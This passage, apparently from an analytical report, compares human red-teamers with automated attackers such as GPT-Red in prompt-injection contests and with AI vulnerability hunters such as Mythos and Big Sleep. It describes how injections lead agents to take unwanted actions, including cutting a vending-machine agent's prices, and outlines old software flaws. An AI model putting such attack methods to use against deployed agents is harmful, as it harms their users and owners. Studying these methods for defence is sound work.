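A salaried team therefore seems better suited to finding a single deep exploit, since its members are paid even in months when they find nothing and can share half-finished ideas. No experiment seems to have compared such a team with a bounty or an audit contest on the same system, so this conclusion rests on the incentives and on the research about scattered clues. Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that more rivals help on problems that combine several fields, but one person could solve those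 problems in little more than an hour.

An owner can also hold a contest between teams, whose members share what they find only with each other. Microsoft let teams enter a contest to smuggle instructions past the defences of an AI email assistant. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), the team with the second-highest score was five people from the security company Trend Micro, who said their experience building detectors for such attacks had helped them early on.

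## People against automated attackers on AI models

The contestants in these competitions mostly write their attacks by hand. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early contest to make language models disobey their instructions, in which people solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days and never solved the tenth. Some teams built programs to test many prompts at once, but people typed most of the prompts. Purely automated attackers could not compete with skilled people at the time. One well-known method needed 500 rounds of 512 queries to find a single short string of text, and according to *The Attacker Moves Second*, human experts routinely did better by trial and error.

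Researchers have since compared people with several kinds of automated attacker. In 2024 and early 2025, the attackers were programs that contestants wrote for their own use. In October 2025, the attacker was an AI model that kept revising its attacks, and in July 2026 it was a model that OpenAI had trained to attack other models.

### People with and without programs

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* analyses 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In many of the challenges, the user has to extract a secret from a language model. Users could type messages into a chat window or send them from a program, for which the site supplied example code. They saw the model's replies but not its inner workings.

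Only 2 percent of individual attempts succeeded. The study's main success rates, 69.5 percent for automated approaches and 47.6 percent for manual ones, instead count user-challenge pairs, treating all of one user's attempts at one challenge as a single success or failure. A pair counts as automated if the user ran a program at any point. The study gives automation's share as 5.2 percent, which it describes as a share of users in one place and of attacks in another. The figure matches the share of pairs that involved automation (347 of 6,627), but neither of those descriptions.

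Automation's share of attempts must have been much larger. Manual sessions averaged 8 attempts, and there were 18,944 of them, which makes about 150,000 attempts and leaves roughly 30 percent of the total for automated sessions. (The study also gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session. That can't be right for all 868 of them, because it would come to almost twice the number of attempts in the whole dataset.)

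| | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of user and challenge | 6,280 | 347 |
| Pairs solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Challenges with the higher success rate | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Challenges that at least one user solved | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Median time to a solution | 1.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes |

The 22-point gap is hard to interpret because users chose their own method. Hardly anyone writes a program for a challenge that takes a minute and a half by hand, so automation is used more often on hard challenges, which should lower its success rate. But people who write programs are probably more skilled and more determined than people who make only a few attempts, which should raise it.

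Determination alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 people attempt a challenge. Fifty are casual visitors who solve it 30 percent of the time, and fifty are determined people who solve it 70 percent of the time, whatever method they use. If five of the determined people write a program and everyone else works by hand, the success rate is 70 percent with automation and 49 percent without it, even though automation helped nobody. Crucible's success rates and share of automation are almost the same as these.

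Comparing users on the same challenge, as the third row of the table does, removes differences in difficulty but not differences between users. Dreadnode's method of identifying automation makes this problem worse. The researchers inferred automation from the logs, first labelling sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated. They labelled the less obvious cases using two AI models and a statistical classifier that relied most on the number of requests. A user who gave up after five tries therefore almost always counts as a manual failure. The researchers also think they probably mistook some manual sessions for automated ones.

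In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the user had also worked by hand. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for purely automated ones. This difference could arise even if working by hand did no harm, because users had more reason to try it when their programs failed.

The gap between manual and automated attacks nearly disappears when each group's solutions are pooled. Between them, users working by hand solved 28 of the 30 challenges, and users with programs solved 29. Only about 20 people in all had tried the two challenges that nobody solved by hand, and only about two had tried automation on the one that no program solved. This comparison is also uneven, because the manual group had 18 times as many user-challenge pairs. And since people wrote the programs and decided what they should try, the Crucible results compare people with and without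 tools more than they compare people against an optimizer.

### One run of a search against several hundred people

*The Attacker Moves Second* comes closer to a direct comparison. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested whether 12 published defences for language models would survive attackers who adapt to them. They ran several automated attacks and held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The seven highest scorers shared $14,600, and there were also $200 prizes for short attacks.

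The researchers had results from both people and an automated search for 29 scenarios. Each scenario paired a model, usually protected by one of the defences, with an office task such as handling messages or bookings. The attacker had to use prompt injection to make the model take a specific unwanted action. The search kept a collection of candidate attacks, had a language model propose changes to them, and used another model's scores and comments to decide what to try next. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

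The participants had less information about their targets than the search did. They saw the models under false names, and nobody told them that a defence might be in place. In some runs, the search received the defence's estimate of how suspicious each attack looked.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run per scenario | 69% |
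| The other two people who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The search's 69 percent is 20 scenarios and the best individual's 75 percent is about 22, a lead of only about two scenarios. Only three people tried every scenario, and they were probably not typical entrants. They also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, whereas the search had the same budget for each. The individual results therefore suggest little more than that the search was roughly as good as a very committed contestant.

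Up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, and together they broke all 29. The comparison counts only one run of the search, which broke 20. How much this difference matters depends on why the search failed on the other nine. If it had a 69 percent chance of breaking each scenario in every run, three runs would have broken about 97 percent of them. If it could never break those nine, more runs would not have helped. Results varied a lot between runs, so more runs would probably have broken at least some of the nine. The search also usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so starting it again would probably have helped more than giving the same run more queries.

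The best participant also needed fewer queries than the search, as few as 50, but the participants together may have made far more. The study counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it within a given number of queries, and that number seems to apply to each person separately. If 300 people each made 50 queries, they would have made 15,000 in total, almost 20 times the search's limit.

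The researchers concluded that attacks by human experts were still a valuable addition to automated ones, "at least for now". That was reasonable for an owner to conclude in October 2025, because an owner who relied on this search as the researchers ran it would have missed weaknesses that the contest found in nine scenarios, though further runs might have found some of them. The search also wasn't particularly inventive. At a glance, the researchers saw no strategy in its successful attacks that they didn't already know from publications or the internet.

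### Training an attacker against defenders that learn

The search in that study did not change the model that proposed the attacks, so whatever it learned about one scenario was lost when the next began. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, learns from its attacks permanently. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe its training as self-play, which means that an attacker and its opponents train at the same time by playing against each other. One round goes roughly like this:

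1. The training program chooses a defending model and an ordinary task for it, such as answering a question with the help of a web search.
2. It gives the attacker a harmful goal, for example to obtain simulated private data, and one place where it may insert or change text, such as a single search result.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, sees how it reacts, and revises them.
4. The attacker submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject it if the attacker has changed anything that a real outsider couldn't.
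5. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes its task.
6. The program adjusts both models so that the behaviour that earned rewards becomes more likely.

The defender, unlike a fixed grader, learns to resist an attack that works, so the attacker's rewards fall and it has to find another attack. Wallace and colleagues saw this during training, as the attacker's success rate repeatedly dropped and recovered. When they trained an attacker against defenders that didn't learn, it did well against those defenders but worse against others.

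Attackers also tended to settle on one narrow style when they faced only one defender. OpenAI therefore used many different defenders, so that GPT-Red had to look for the weaknesses of each. In an earlier test with nine defenders, attacks found against one did not always work against the other eight.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for the company's recent commercial models. An attacker like this may write only one attack in a test, but it has learned from a very large number of earlier attacks, far more than any human contestant has practiced.

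OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's prompt injection contest of late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, "compared to 13% for humans".

An ordinary GPT-5.5 took the same test. It did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it on the target. It did considerably better when it could test its attacks first, and GPT-Red did better still. Since the model roughly matched the human score of 13 percent without seeing how the target reacted, that score is unlikely to be the best that the 464 contestants could do together.

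### What the 13 percent counts

OpenAI's announcement describes the measure as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues call it an average attack success rate. The contest produced several figures that could fit either description, and Dziemian and colleagues give enough detail to rule out some of them.

| Way of counting people's success | Figure from the contest | Could it be the 13 percent? |
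|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts on a model | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model | No, too low |
| Share of attacks submitted for judging, all models | 12.8% | Possibly |
| Share of stored attacks that work when replayed | 2.5% to 53%, depending on the model | Possibly |
| Share of scenarios in which anyone broke GPT-5.1 | At least 35% | No, too high |

The lower limit of 35 percent comes from a collection of successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues compiled after the contest. It contains 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine for any one scenario, so contestants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. The main part of the contest had 37. The true share is higher because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second half and never faced some of the 37. If the 13 percent figure were the share of scenarios that anyone broke, it would mean about five scenarios.

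The 12.8 percent is close to OpenAI's number, probably by coincidence. The 12.8 percent covers all 13 models, and the GPT models were harder to break than most, so the share for GPT-5.1 alone was probably lower.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the human score comes from replayed attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model and tried each one on every model. Wallace and colleagues write that their dataset consists of situations with human-written attacks, and that they replaced each attack with a new one written by GPT-Red. If so, the human score is the share of the original attacks that work on GPT-5.1. But contestants had aimed most of those attacks at other models, and only 109 of the 2,679 (4 percent) had originally succeeded against GPT-5.1.

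On either reading, the comparison shows that an optimizer beat a typical human attack, but not that it beat the group as a whole. Testing that would require comparing GPT-Red's 84 percent with the share of scenarios in which at least one person broke GPT-5.1, which is somewhere between 35 and 100 percent. GPT-Red may well have beaten the group by that measure too. It would also be fair to let GPT-Red submit several attacks per scenario, which could only raise its score.

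Other conditions differed as well:

- GPT-5.1 received fewer attempts than any other model in the contest, so people had less opportunity to find its weaknesses.
- The crowd was smaller in practice than 464 people. Between 130 and 160 attacked most of the models, and the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88 percent of all activity.
- In most scenarios, a second judge checked that the agent's reply to its user did not give the attack away. Among the models that were hardest to break, only 24 to 46 percent of the attacks that produced the harmful action also passed this check. If OpenAI's copy of the contest was less strict, GPT-Red had an easier task.
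- In the contest GPT-5.1 answered without its reasoning mode. If OpenAI turned that mode on, as it did in later tests, GPT-Red may have had the more difficult target.

Even so, the rise from the level of an ordinary human attack to GPT-Red's 84 percent is large, and OpenAI can repeat the exercise on every new model without recruiting anybody. After practising on a simulated version, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, one of which was to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

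### New kinds of attack

Wallace and colleagues caution that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may find new situations to attack or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red never tries. The test was limited because OpenAI had already chosen the situation, the harmful goal and the place for the attacker's text, while somebody attacking a real product can choose all three. For example, a tester might realise that an agent also reads the names of attached files, but a score on a fixed list of scenarios would not reflect that discovery.

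There is little evidence on who finds new kinds of attack. OpenAI says that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, which worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time. An outside team discovered it independently at about the same time. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks from the human contest into 27 strategies. The one with the highest success rate, 4.3 percent, has the same name as OpenAI's discovery, so some contestants had probably come at least close to the same idea. The two success rates can't be compared because they come from different kinds of test. People may have had the idea first and the optimizer then learned to use it much better, which would fit the other results.

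### Stored attacks against a newer model

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, to resist them. Wallace and colleagues then replayed the stored human attacks from the contest against GPT-5.6. All of them failed, though the grader mistakenly recorded one success. GPT-Red, which could write new attacks for the new model, still succeeded in just under 4 percent of its attempts.

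The stored attacks scored zero and the optimizer scored 4 percent, but no people took part in this test, so it doesn't compare people with the optimizer. Contestants had written the stored attacks months earlier for other models and could not revise them when they failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* had warned against this kind of test, because defences that stop nearly all stored attacks often fall to an attacker who can adapt.

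Such a collection quickly loses its value. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks, many failed even on the model that each had originally broken. Attacks on weak models were nearly useless against strong ones, and none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, but the collection contained only 44 of them, compared with 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger model can therefore be expected to resist most of the attacks that a contest produces.

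GPT-Red's 4 percent success rate is per attempt, so 25 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. The rate also measures GPT-5.6 against an attacker that helped train it. KataGo's developers similarly trained the Go program on a known attack, but newly trained attackers still beat it in most games. An attacker that did not help train GPT-5.6, whether human or automated, might do better against it than GPT-Red does.

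### From October 2025 to late 2026

Automated attackers improved a great deal in this period. In October 2025, a single run of a search by an untrained model did about as well as a committed contestant. Nine months later, an untrained model that couldn't test its attacks was about level with the average human attack, and a model that had trained against other models did far better. The human contests kept much the same format, but their targets became harder to break. Participating companies also receive the successful attacks on their models, which helps make the contest results out of date.

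The two comparisons can't be joined into one trend because they counted human success differently. People led by 100 to 69 percent in the earlier study, where any participant's success counted for the whole group. They trailed by 13 to 84 percent in OpenAI's, which measured how often typical attacks succeeded. If OpenAI had used the earlier rule, the human figure would have been at least 35 percent and possibly much higher. If the earlier study had used OpenAI's rule, people would almost certainly have lost in 2025 as well, because only a small share of the contest's submissions succeeded against most of the models.

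Later studies have not settled the question. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) suggest that human red-teaming may be close to saturation, because attacks from Gray Swan's contests now work less than 1 percent of the time on some of the newest models. But this result also comes from replayed attacks, and no people attempted the scenarios in which the paper's automated attacker succeeded.

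Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, had people and automated attackers work on the same kind of task. They paid seven experts about $20,000 for a total of 144 hours attacking four models that were doing simulated banking tasks. The experts could see the models' replies and tool use. One of the two automated attackers used reinforcement learning to improve short additions to a fixed text, and the other was an AI agent that wrote and revised whole attacks.

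The researchers wanted to test a defence, so they pooled all the attacks in their main results instead of ranking the attackers. They tried every attack on six models and counted a task as broken if any attack worked. Without the defence, the pool broke 14.3 percent of the tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 19 percent for GPT-5.5 and 97.6 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Seven attacks that the researchers had written in advance had succeeded against these models at most 1.5 percent of the time, on a wider range of tasks. Attackers who could adapt were much more dangerous, but the pooled figures don't show how much the experts added to what the programs had found.

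Pooling the experts' and programs' results suits an owner who only wants to know whether a model is safe. But experts cost about $139 an hour, so an owner would also want to know whether they broke anything that the programs missed.

No published study seems to have repeated the October 2025 comparison with an attacker like GPT-Red. Such a study would need a few hundred people and a few hundred independent runs of the attacker on the same scenarios, with the same access to the target and the same rule for counting success. The human half already exists. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, several AI companies are sponsoring a three-week public bug bounty on prompt injection, with large prizes, in which people attack agents in the form customers use. If the companies ran their own automated attackers on the same agents during those weeks, they could count successes by people and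 by automated attackers in the same way.

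## People against AI at finding software flaws

People have attacked language models for only a few years, but they have attacked operating systems, web browsers and encryption libraries for decades. Many have tried hard, because finding a serious flaw can earn them a bounty or let them steal. If groups of people can find nearly every exploit in any kind of system, they should be able to do so in this older software. An AI system that searches it today can find only the flaws that remain.

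Most of the available figures count vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might be able to use. A vulnerability leads to an exploit only if somebody works out how to use it, which can be much harder than finding it.

### Three old flaws

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find and fix vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic at first kept these models from the public because they were so good at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they searched open-source programs with the first one:

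1. The model ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain a vulnerability.
2. Many copies of the model start work, each on a different file, so that they don't all find the same flaw.
3. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to test its guesses.
4. It reports that it found nothing, or it describes a flaw and supplies an input that demonstrates it.
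5. A further copy reads each report and throws out flaws that are real but trivial.

The oldest flaw they describe was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. In 1998, OpenBSD added a feature that lets a computer report to a sender which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code checked where each reported part ended but not where it began, so an attacker could claim that a part began about two billion places away from the real data. At that distance the arithmetic overflowed, and the program treated one number as both below a lower limit and above a higher one. It then tried to write to a memory address that didn't exist, and the machine crashed. For 27 years, anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could have crashed it this way.

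A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. FFmpeg divides each picture into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each area belongs to. The number 65,535 in this table means that the area belongs to no slice. Pictures in normal videos have only a few slices, but an attacker could make a picture with 65,536, one of them numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat an area outside the picture as part of that slice and write data where it shouldn't. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code.

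FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. Anthropic reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The flaw appears only if the picture also has an extremely large number of slices, which random changes to a video file will practically never produce. Someone who reads the code can see that 65,535 is a special value. The flaw was not among the most dangerous, though, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to turn into a working exploit.

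In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) report a third flaw, which they found in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Thousands of developers maintain the kernel's 30 million lines of code and review each other's changes, and a Google fuzzer has tested it continuously since 2016. The flaw still survived from January 2022 to March 2026. It appears only when one part of the kernel is sending data while another part is changing the network settings. A fuzzer gets no sign that it is close until both happen at once. An AI agent identified which functions belonged together and directed the fuzzer to concentrate on them.

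These cases are weaker evidence against human searchers than they seem, because a list of AI discoveries leaves out every flaw that people had already found and fixed. A flaw's age also doesn't show how many people examined that part of the code, or how carefully.

Another of Bajaj and colleagues' discoveries suggests that the problem is often a lack of attention. According to a comment in the core of Apple's operating systems, a program should reuse a storage area if it was large enough, but the line below the comment reused the area if it was too small. The mistake survived for two and a half years, although Apple pays up to $2 million for the most serious kind of exploit. Bajaj and colleagues call it trivial to identify for someone who looks at that code and knows what to look for. A large enough group of competent readers would surely have found it, but the AI had the capacity to read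 code that nobody else was reading.

### The flood of 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners using AI to search for flaws on a large scale found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in roughly the first month. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, already had years of reports from people to compare with AI's findings. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. That is almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025, or roughly five times the 2025 pace. Mozilla later fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing a newer model, Mythos Preview.

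However, a new method may not keep finding flaws as quickly as it does at first, when it can draw on those that have built up over many years. Once it has found the ones within its reach, it can find more only as programmers write them. Fuzzers followed much the same pattern.

Google's Chrome browser security team used its own AI agents, and one of them found a flaw that had survived for more than 13 years. The flaw let a web page that had already taken over part of Chrome trick the rest of the browser into reading files on the user's computer. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two Chrome releases fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Google patched over 1,800 security bugs between January and late July 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

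The increase also shows in the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. Bajaj and colleagues report 48,244 new entries for 2025. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 93,450 for 2026 by November 9, about 2.3 times as many per day.

AI is probably the main reason for the rise, but the catalogue doesn't reliably record how each flaw was found. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, could attribute only 442 entries, or about 0.5 percent, to Anthropic. Many Glasswing findings are still secret or have no entry, but the rise would clearly have been large without those findings.

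Some of the new flaws are serious. A Google analysis found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely than others to let an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine (reported in Kovacs 2026, *Google*). But VulnCheck knows of only two of Anthropic's 442 that attackers have used. That is little evidence of how dangerous the rest were, since attackers need to exploit only a few flaws, and a flaw fixed in time may never hurt anyone.

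### Big Sleep against a fuzzer

The most careful comparison of an AI system with an older way of finding vulnerabilities is *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities. It compares two systems that search V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript in web pages. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, generates huge numbers of JavaScript programs and checks whether any crash V8. Big Sleep, an AI agent, reads the latest code changes once a day and writes a test to demonstrate any suspected bug.

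Both systems check new code automatically and report to the same bug tracker. Groß counted their reports from April to September 2026 in three ways:

| What counts | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes twice across the three counts. The first overstates Big Sleep's results, because Big Sleep initially reported many configuration problems that matter little for security. The second overstates Fuzzilli's, because one flaw can cause slightly different crashes, and its reporting software sometimes treats these as separate flaws. Groß considers the third count the best and calls the result roughly a tie. If a fair coin were tossed 82 times, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 37 would occur more than 40 percent of the time.

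There is no comparison of cost. Google has worked on making the fuzzing cheaper but has not yet done the same for Big Sleep, so Groß thinks any figure for the cost per bug would be premature.

Groß gives two estimates of how much the systems' findings overlap. Project Zero compared the specific bugs that each system had reported and found a 25 percent overlap. This method tends to underestimate the overlap. For example, if Fuzzilli finds a flaw within hours and a programmer fixes it the same day, Big Sleep cannot report it. Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how much the systems' findings could in theory overlap, and the result was roughly 60 percent.

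The choice between these estimates makes a big difference to what an owner should conclude. Suppose that overlap means the share of all the distinct vulnerabilities that both systems found, and apply each estimate to the lists of 45 and 37:

| | 25% overlap | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 16 | 31 |
| Found only by Big Sleep | 29 | 14 |
| Found only by Fuzzilli | 21 | 6 |
| Rough total, including those neither found | 104 | 54 |

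The last row uses a method that biologists use to count animals. If the two systems search independently, Big Sleep should find the same share of Fuzzilli's vulnerabilities as of all the vulnerabilities that exist. With 16 in common, it found 16 of Fuzzilli's 37, or 43 percent. If its own 45 are also 43 percent of the total, then

total ≈ 45 × 37 / 16 ≈ 104

The two systems together would have missed about 38 vulnerabilities with an overlap of 25 percent, and about three with an overlap of 60 percent. Neither figure is reliable, because the 60 percent comes from a different set of bugs and the systems don't search independently. If both easily find the same easy flaws, the true total is higher than the formula's estimate. Still, finding mostly different flaws with two good searchers suggests that many more may remain.

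Groß recommends using both systems because a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of them. The Chrome team still finds fuzzing especially good at catching bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

Big Sleep and Fuzzilli are both programs, so comparing them doesn't show whether Big Sleep is better than a team of people. But the comparison does show that even a much simpler searcher can add a lot to what a language model finds. The strongest argument for keeping human searchers is also that they find different flaws.

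### Prizes and audits

Bounties put people and AI on more equal terms, since they usually pay for a valid exploit regardless of how it was found. In April 2026, Google began offering $250,000 for an exploit that lets a web page run a program outside Chrome's protections. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, became the first to win the reward. XBOW built its exploit between August 2 and August 7, combining three flaws in different parts of the browser.

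Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months for such an exploit, which is two to three years of one person's work. No team attempted the same task under the same conditions, and XBOW benefits from a dramatic contrast. But even if the estimate is several times too high, the difference would still be large. It also changes who can afford to try, because at the same odds of success, six days of work would pay for itself with about a fifteenth of the bounty that three months of work requires, not counting the cost of the AI.

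Nobody knows how many people tried for the first reward, so winning it doesn't show that AI would usually beat people to it. XBOW's staff also chose how to divide the work among the agents, so the winner was a group of people with AI.

The Linux flaw earned a smaller prize of $10,000 from Google's kernelCTF programme, which pays for working attacks on the kernel. This case shows what the agent and a human expert each contributed. The agent worked out the cause of the crash in several hours without help, but spent two days failing to turn it into an exploit because one of the kernel's defences always stopped the program too early. The expert saw that an unrelated piece of networking code could delay the second half of the error just long enough. The agent completed most of the remaining steps, although the expert had to correct its choice of technique.

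People might be expected to make this kind of connection between distant facts better than a model, but it is doubtful whether a model from late 2026 would have needed the expert. Bajaj and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 for the kernel, and newer models have improved most at this stage. When Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same set of Firefox vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

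Tests without human competitors also show AI's progress at finding software flaws. In August 2025, the finalists' systems in a contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, models' scores rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

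Smart contracts make a direct comparison easier, because professional auditors write down every flaw they find in a fixed piece of code. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes a test in which the audit company Dedaub hid eight of its own reports and ran AI agents on the same code to see which flaws they would catch.

This design is a good way to measure how many of the auditors' findings an agent can reproduce, but a poor way to decide who is better, because it treats the auditors' reports as the correct answers. The auditors get a perfect score by definition, and a real flaw that only the agent found looks like a false alarm until somebody checks it. A fair version would mix both sides' findings, have judges assess them without knowing where each came from, and use code whose audit reports the models could not have seen in training. Dedaub sells audits by people, so it has an interest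 in showing that AI alone is not enough, though it also has the expertise to recognize when that is true.

### Checking the reports

A suspicion about a line of code is of little use until somebody has checked that the flaw is real, that it matters, and that nobody has reported it already. If each report takes the same time to check, then

checking time per useful flaw = time per report / share of reports that are useful

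Google says that checking one Chrome report used to take from 5 minutes to more than 30. If each check takes 15 minutes, finding one useful report takes 16 minutes when 94 percent of reports are useful, and more than an hour when only 24 percent are. Both percentages come from Glasswing.

The higher one is Anthropic's. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of November 2, 2026:

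| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The reported total includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without the outside review, and some of these may be false.

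The 94.2 percent overstates the share of candidates that were new and worth fixing, because it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Reviewers also give priority to the most serious candidates, so the rate might be quite different for the 31,590 they haven't reached. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 candidates that the model rated as high or critical. They found that 91 percent were real but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them.

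The lower percentage comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and looked at 34 of them. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were real but of low severity. The other nine were still undecided, so 6 of the 25 decided reports, or 24 percent, were useful.

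The maintainer of radare2, a free tool for analysing programs, had the opposite experience with the same service. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), 372 reports arrived in one email, each with instructions for reproducing the problem, and none was false. The two maintainers may have judged reports differently, since a reproducible crash is a real bug, but Stenberg also had to decide whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

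Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. At 5 to 30 minutes each, checking 372 reports takes 31 to 186 hours. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and under the project's rules, known vulnerabilities should be public and fixed within 24 hours. Checking all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidates would take roughly 3,200 to 19,000 hours, and fixing them would take far longer.

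In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck published a harsh review of the project's results. After removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings from the 7,349 in Anthropic's public ledger, he counted 217 marked as fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, and 193 not yet reported. He also noted that Anthropic had added almost 12,000 candidates to its total since early September, while the number of fixes in the ledger had risen by only 15.

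Garrity's count of 217 fixes is well below the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard, which includes every fix that Anthropic knows a maintainer has released. Fixes may take longer to appear in the ledger. Either way, maintainers have fixed only 4 to 12 percent of what Anthropic reported to them.

VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is less reasonable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Cornelißen (2026) also objects in *Glasswing* that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. The low number of fixes is therefore only weak evidence that the findings are worthless. It is fairly strong evidence that AI now finds flaws faster than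 people can deal with them, and several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

AI can also help with the later stages, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. Few of the repairs blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking something else.

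Duplicates are a growing part of the burden. The number in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 in early November, according to VulnCheck. A late update of the records may explain part of the rise, but Garrity argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report it first. VulnCheck also notes an earlier case in which a company called AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. A duplicate wastes time, but it also shows that more than one party could find the flaw.

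People also make false reports. In the Stanford study, professionals made fewer of them than ARTEMIS did. But Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, considers the model's rate of false reports better than that of human testers. It gives no figures for this comparison. The two results are about a year of AI progress apart, and Cloudflare's engineers knew the code, which makes false reports easier to weed out.

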